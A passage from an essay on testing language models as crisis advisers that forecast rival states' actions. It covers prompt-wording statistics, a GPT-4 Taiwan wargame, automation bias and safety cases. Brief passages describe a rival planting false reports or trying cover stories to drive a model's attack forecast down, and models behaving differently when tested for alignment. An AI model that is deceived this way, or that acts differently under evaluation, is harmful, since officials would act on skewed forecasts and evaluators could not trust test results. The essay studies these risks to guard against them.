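Spreading answers over many wordings is also more efficient than repeating one. If a model's average severity error varies between wordings with a standard deviation of σ_w, and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of σ_r, then w wordings with r runs each give an average with a standard error of

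√(σ_w²/w + σ_r²/(w × r)).

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 between wordings (σ_w) and 6 between runs of the same wording (σ_r). One wording run 100 times has a standard error of √(9 + 0.36) = 3.06, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. Twelve wordings run five times each have a standard error of √(0.75 + 0.6) = 1.16, from only 60 answers. Neither standard error includes the uncertainty from having few crises.

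The report of the test should then give the spread beside the mean, as in this invented example.

| Condition | Mean severity error | Lowest and highest of 12 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| English, advising Washington | +4.0 | +1.2 to +7.1 |
| English, advising a neutral country | +3.4 | +0.6 to +6.0 |
| Russian, advising a neutral country | −0.5 | −3.3 to +2.4 |

This model over-predicts severity in English regardless of the wording, and the role makes little difference. The bias disappears in Russian, so the claim that the model "has an escalation bias of +4" would be wrong for anyone using it in Russian.

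Varying the prompt cannot reveal an error that every version produces. League and Dawson compare running one model a thousand times to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, since the reading becomes precise but stays wrong. They argue that detecting such an error takes calibration against something outside the model. In a backtest, the rival's recorded action provides that outside check.

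### When a better prompt hides the bias

A tester who finds an escalation bias could add a sentence about de-escalation to the prompt and adjust it until the average error reaches zero. This can remove the measured bias while making the forecasts worse.

Suppose a model predicts a severity of 24 in two crises and 6.5 in eight others. The first two end in invasion (28), and nothing happens in the other eight (0). The average prediction is 10 and the average outcome is 5.6, so the severity error is +4.4. A new prompt halves every prediction, and the error shrinks to −0.6. But the model now predicts 12 for the two crises that ended in invasion, which is 16 points too low, while the old prompt was only 4 points too low. A leader would have been better off with the old prompt, despite its larger severity error.

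A prompt may also remove a bias only from the questions the tester asks. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* cites a study in which telling models to be unbiased could increase their geopolitical bias. In research on social stereotypes, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that none of the bias-reducing prompts it tested worked consistently across models, tasks and social groups. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), models had bias scores of 0.01 to 0.08 when the questions stated the social group, and 0.23 to 0.39 when they only hinted at it. Stereotypes differ greatly from crisis forecasts, but a model might similarly give a reassuring answer to "Will the rival attack?" and still assume an attack when asked about something else.

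Elbaum and Panter could fairly reply that a government will use a model together with a prompt, so the test should cover the tuned combination. That is right, as long as the tester tunes the prompt on some crises and scores it on others, as with simulations of history. The tester should also publish results for the original prompt, so readers can see how much of the improvement depends on a sentence that a user might delete.

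Indirect questions can help a tester find a bias that a new prompt has removed from one answer but not from others. Besides asking whether the rival will invade by 1 June, the tester can ask whether the rival's neighbour will call up reserves or whether airlines will stop flying to the region by the same date. If the new prompt lowers the probability of an invasion from 0.5 to 0.1 but leaves the other two at 0.6, those two forecasts probably still reflect a high probability of war. The tester can score the indirect questions too, because each has a recorded answer.

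## What a crisis adviser must show before it is relied on

A model could pass every test described so far and still be a dangerous adviser, because a backtest covers only past crises and the next one may not resemble them. Even a model that made no disastrous forecast in 73 independent crises might make one in as many as 4% of future crises, because an event that has not happened in n independent cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n.

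The rivals in a backtest were not trying to fool a language model, but a present-day rival might. Pozniak and Sania warn that governments depend on a few suppliers, and that their counterparts can exploit those suppliers' weaknesses. A government that guesses which commercial model its opponent uses can buy access to it, describe a planned mobilisation, and try out cover stories until the model's forecast of an attack drops. A tester can plant a few false reports in a packet and measure how far the forecast moves, but cannot learn from an archive how hard a future rival will try to deceive the model.

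A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports. A model could easily tell a question about Korea in 1950 from one about a live crisis.

Finally, an accurate forecast can do harm if people give it too much weight. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders who work with AI risk automation bias, deferring to the AI instead of using their own judgement. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who share the same models lose the variety of views that helps them notice what others missed. If three allied governments consult the same model and each gets a probability of 0.8, they may wrongly treat the agreement as confirmation.

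### Why governments want one anyway

The alternative to an imperfect model is human analysts, who misjudged Korea, Egypt and Cuba. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that analysts are short of time, can read only part of what arrives, and may cling to established ideas. They see two especially promising uses for AI, which are tracking signs of conflict across more data than people can read and listing possible outcomes immediately after a shock. They think the second could be particularly valuable for regions or topics that usually get little attention from intelligence services. This is the strongest part of their case, because a model's forecast, even if mediocre, would realistically be the only one available for many countries.

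Their evidence that AI can predict attacks is thinner. One of their examples is Raven Sentry, a US military tool that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. The Taliban attacked often enough to provide plenty of test cases, but wars between states are rare.

Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that Britain and the United States first agree on shared data standards, then build a set of models to assist analysts, and then run an integrated simulation thousands of times to explore how conflicts might start. They want analysts to compare the models' outputs as data points, not treat them as finished intelligence. That is a sensible limit, but running the simulation thousands of times would not correct any mistaken assumption it makes about the rival.

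A model might also correct human bias. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, accepts that decision-support tools could in theory make up for people's clouded judgement, but points to research in which models escalated. Models are unlikely to correct a bias they share with people, such as overestimating how rational others are.

### Two councils and one Taiwan crisis

A small wargame shows how an adviser's caution might affect what a rival does. George Mason University's National Security Institute held it in December 2023 with the university's Mercatus Center, and *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes it. Two councils, each representing nine senior American officials, handled the same crisis. People played the officials in one council, and GPT-4 played all nine in the other. Institute staff played China and responded to each council separately over three turns of about 40 minutes.

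| Turn | What China did | Human council | GPT-4 council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surrounded a disabled American destroyer | Reach the ship, using lethal force if necessary | Act only in self-defence and open high-level talks |
| 2 | Blocked trade routes and jammed communications, while Taiwan suffered cyberattacks | Prepare to escort merchant ships and disrupt the jamming by cyberattack | Help Taiwan's cyber defences and sanction some Chinese commanders |
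| 3 | Embargoed electronics and massed troops near the Kinmen and Matsu islands; a laser disabled an American satellite | Impose sweeping sanctions, begin escorts and warn that attacks on American forces are acts of war | Raise military readiness, condemn China and manage the space debris |
| End | | China pulls back and reopens military contacts | China seizes both islands and continues its blockade |

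The China team took GPT-4's moves as a sign that Washington was not committed to defending Taiwan. The human council had decided not to use force to protect the two small islands. It told Beijing only that taking them would be a serious escalation and that America would defend Taiwan's main island, and China backed away.

Jaffer and Jones suggest that the human council's aggressive signals deterred China and that GPT-4's restraint invited an attack. This is plausible, but each council played only once. If a coin toss had decided each ending, there would have been a one in four chance of this exact result. Jaffer and Jones also acknowledge that the Americans who played China may have been mirror-imaging. The China team was not fully separate from the human council's discussions, so it may have learned about the council's resolve from more than the council's official moves.

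The result also contrasts with an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who included the designer of the scenario that George Mason adapted. They found GPT-4 more prone to escalate than human experts, whereas in the George Mason game it was more cautious than the human players. The two exercises used different players, instructions and choices. GPT-4 also left some questions unanswered in the George Mason game, and the organisers didn't repeat them because they wanted to keep the game realistic.

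A rival's action can depend on what one's own side does. A probability of 0.2 that China will take the islands might be right if America escorts ships and far too low if it does not. An adviser therefore has to state which American policy its forecast assumes.

The game also produced some evidence for using models to suggest options, which is much easier than predicting which option a rival will choose. GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human council had considered. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them.

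### How people use a model's advice

The organisers assumed the president would carry out each council's recommendations in full, so the game could not show how a leader would treat a model's advice. No published experiment appears to have tested how officials use a model's forecast of a rival's actions in a crisis.

In the closest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore make officials defer to it more. However, the participants were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft is a far more definite task than judging what a government intends.

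*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) found that the outputs of simulations for emergency planning vary from run to run and are hard to validate, so helping people trust them to the right degree is a central design problem. The simulations became useful under specific conditions, as a complement to existing tools. Emergency planners can adjust their trust through drills and fairly frequent emergencies, but officials who handle nuclear crises have almost no such opportunities.

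A model's speed may also affect people's judgement. In the Arctic game, according to Wolfe, some participants felt constant pressure because the model playing Russia replied so quickly. Its moves also split the allied officers over whether to be assertive or restrained. The model was their opponent, but an adviser that updates its forecast every few minutes might also rush the people it is supposed to help.

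A direct experiment would be cheap. Researchers could give the same information packets to three groups of analysts. One group would work without a model, another would see the model's forecast before writing their own, and the last would write their own forecast first and then have a chance to revise it. On some questions the researchers would secretly replace the model's forecast with a bad one. For the last group, they could measure deference as

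(final forecast − first forecast) / (model's forecast − first forecast).

An analyst who starts with a forecast of 0.2, sees the model's forecast of 0.6 and settles on 0.5 has closed three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. A group that moves as far towards the model's bad forecasts as towards its good ones is deferring to the model without judging its forecasts.

### Safety cases and bounded tasks

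Several writers have proposed conditions that language models should meet before governments use them. Matlin (2026) sets one of the strictest in *Position*, arguing that officials should not let a wargame that relies on language models shape their plans, doctrine, policies or handling of a crisis unless it has a safety case that others can audit. Until then, Matlin would use open-ended games only to stress-test the models. Matlin also names five ways in which such games can fail.

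| Failure mode | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials present a choice they had already made as the game's finding |
| Adjudication opacity | A model rules that a blockade has failed, and nobody can find out why |
| Role collapse | A model playing a reckless leader drifts back to its usual cautious manner |
| Escalation through adjudication | The model that decides the results of moves keeps producing incidents that push the sides towards war |
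| Failure of strategic imagination | No player thinks of the move a real rival would make, such as shipping missiles to Cuba in secret |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and decision-makers receive the result. Nuclear power and other dangerous industries already use safety cases. The idea would carry over to a forecasting model, with a claim such as "analysts who write their own forecasts of territorial disputes before consulting this model will forecast no worse than they would without it".

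Outside reviewers can find problems in a safety case. Barrett (2026) reports a review of a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was incapable of scheming against its developers. The reviewers found important concerns despite limited contact with the company. But a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger partly because they assumed that an aircraft with about thirty years of successful flying must be safe. People may make the same assumption about a model with a good record in backtests.

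Lamparth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could guarantee how a leading language model would behave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still found no method for verifying that an advanced model would not make catastrophically escalatory decisions. A safety case for a crisis adviser would therefore have to rest less on the model itself than on how people use it, including which questions it may answer and what people do before they see its answer.

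One reason to hold a model to Matlin's standard, even though human advisers don't need a safety case, is that one flawed model can repeat its mistake in every office that uses it. Human advisers make partly separate mistakes and can lose their jobs over them. League and Dawson are more permissive and would keep AI players in wargames but calibrate them through controlled, repeated games. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever do well in matrix games, in which players argue over whether their proposed actions would succeed. She argues that human players' grudges, preferences and forgetfulness help a game resemble real decisions. This is a good objection to letting a model stand in for a leader, but a forecaster doesn't have to resemble the person whose actions it predicts.

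Pozniak and Sania start from the work officials do rather than from the model. They would divide foreign policy into limited tasks that evaluators can test, and hold a person accountable for combining the results.

| Task | What the system produces | What evaluators would check |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping governments and their constraints | A map of interests and limits | Coverage, sources, omissions and marked uncertainty |
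| Detecting signs of escalation | A risk assessment linked to evidence | Calibration, false alarms, resistance to manipulation and whether caveats survive |
| Generating options | A menu of policies | Trade-offs, legality and less escalatory alternatives |
| Reviewing draft agreements | Flagged clauses and obligations | Accurate citations, ambiguity and when to call in a person |
| Monitoring compliance | An assessment with unresolved issues | Consistency over time and handling of conflicting sources |

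An adversary forecast belongs in the second row. Testing it separately is practical, but a system can pass each test and still give bad advice overall, for example when it recommends a harsh threat and also predicts that the rival will give way. The combination therefore needs to be tested too.

Little research exists to build on. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of work published between 2018 and April 2026 and found 12 relevant papers. Seven concern strategy games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*. The other five concern real statecraft and include the wargame studies of Rivera and colleagues and of Lamparth and colleagues. None of these five tests forecasts of a rival's next move.

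The true number is probably higher. The researchers screened titles and abstracts by keyword, then examined the top 1,370 candidates. They also checked 500 records that the keywords would have excluded and found no relevant papers. If that was a random sample, up to about 0.6% of the excluded records, or some 470 papers, could be relevant. Pozniak and Sania also acknowledge that governments and their suppliers may have classified evaluations. Even so, outsiders have little evidence for judging a crisis adviser.

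### Six requirements for a forecaster

A safety case for an adversary forecaster could rest on six requirements, each of which guards against a particular failure.

The adviser should state a probability, a deadline and its record on similar questions. Otherwise officials may act on a confidently worded judgement that nobody can score, such as the British one on the Falklands in 1981. The record should cover the same version of the model and include live forecasts as well as backtests.

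A short record can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model has given a probability of 0.1 forty times. If it is well calibrated, about four of the events should have happened, and anything from one to eight would be unremarkable. But if such events actually happened 20% of the time, 59% of such records would still show eight or fewer. Officials should therefore see the actual count, such as "5 of 40", instead of a label such as "well calibrated". Updating the model also makes its past record weaker evidence of how it will perform. Balakrishnan and colleagues want models that learn continuously, but every substantial update would require a new set of tests.

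The adviser should also offer at least one rival explanation of the adversary's conduct, with a probability and evidence that would help decide between the explanations. This guards against mirror-imaging and settling too early on one explanation, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought analysts had done during the war scare of 1983. In September 1962, for example, an adviser might have given a probability of 0.7 to the view that Moscow was only defending Castro and 0.3 to the view that it was building a base to threaten the United States. Photographs of western Cuba could have helped decide between the two.

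An adviser's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. If it gives the defensive explanation a probability of 0.7 and the offensive one 0.3, and puts the chance of ballistic missiles by the end of 1962 at 0.04 under the first and 0.75 under the second, its overall forecast should be 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.25. If its overall forecast is 0.05 instead, an official can ask which number is wrong. A model might still add a weak alternative explanation only because one is required. A tester with records from both sides can check whether the motive documented in the rival's archive was among the model's explanations and how much probability the model gave it.

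The adviser should link every factual claim to a dated document, so that readers can catch invented evidence, leaks and planted reports. When Claude named Iran's new supreme leader too early in the test on the 2026 Middle East war, a link would have shown whether there was a wrongly dated article behind the name or no article. Links would also show when five news stories repeat one agency report. A link doesn't prove that the document influenced the forecast, but a tester can remove the document, ask the question again and see whether the probability changes.

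The adviser should be able to abstain when it has no comparable cases, when the evidence is very thin, or when its answer changes widely with the wording of the question. Forcing it to give a number then would give a leader false precision. However, abstention can make a model's record look better than it should, because the model can skip hard questions. The tester should therefore score each skipped question using the base rate, which an official would have to fall back on. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions with an average Brier score of 0.10, and the base rate scores 0.24 on the other 40. The combined score is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.156. That is slightly worse than an analyst who answers all 100 and averages 0.15, although the model scores much better on the questions it answers.

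An analyst should write down a forecast before seeing the model's. This makes deference to the model easier to detect, keeps analysts in practice and provides the human score that most studies lack. The model shouldn't see the human forecast either, since it may shift its own towards it. Writing down one probability takes only a minute, even in a fast-moving crisis.

Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing forecasts made by people alone, the model alone and the two together. An organisation could do this every week on routine questions. If people with the model forecast no better than people without it, the model is not helping them, however well it scores by itself. If the model alone forecasts better than the combination, people are probably overruling it when they should not.

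The last requirement is a complete log, stored outside the office that uses the adviser. It should contain the packet, the exact question, the model version, every answer, the human forecasts made before and after seeing the answers, and the decision. Without it, officials could reword a question until they liked the answer and cite only that one, which would be what Matlin calls decision laundering. They could also forget the false alarms. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) similarly argues that nobody should run simulations for policy without accountability, and calls for reports on how people develop and use them.

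Wolfe wants the log to record which alternatives the model considered and why it rejected them. The prompt in the Arctic game called for only a short rationale, and the model mostly described what its move would achieve rather than why it preferred that move. A fuller record would help reviewers, but they should treat it with caution because a model's written reasoning can omit knowledge that shaped its forecast, as happened in the tests of simulated ignorance.

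Some uses need fewer safeguards. A model that only suggests which neglected countries an analyst should read about can tolerate many false alarms, so visible sources and a log may be enough. A model that advises a president on whether to strike first needs all six safeguards.

### Human control of nuclear decisions

Official policy mostly concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The essay argues that politics matters more than laws and agreements, since governments can change or ignore them.

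These commitments don't stop a model from shaping the decision. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further than the later agreement with Xi, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An official who passed on a model's forecast without any way to check it would arguably satisfy even that promise. *AI Arms and Influence* notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but predicts that AI will take a growing part in assessing escalation and communicating during crises.

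Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into nuclear command and control (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). The article also reports experts' concern that decisions about nuclear and conventional weapons are becoming harder to keep apart. A rule limited to nuclear launch would not cover advice about a conventional strike that starts a nuclear crisis.

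The usual example of human control is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) argues that such stories are too comforting, and cites a September 2026 CNN report of an incident during the war with Iran involving the American military, AI and false intelligence about a Chinese ship. Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the warning, including that it showed only a few missiles when he expected a real attack to involve many. An official who sees only a model's probability, without its sources or a competing explanation, has much less basis for doubting it.
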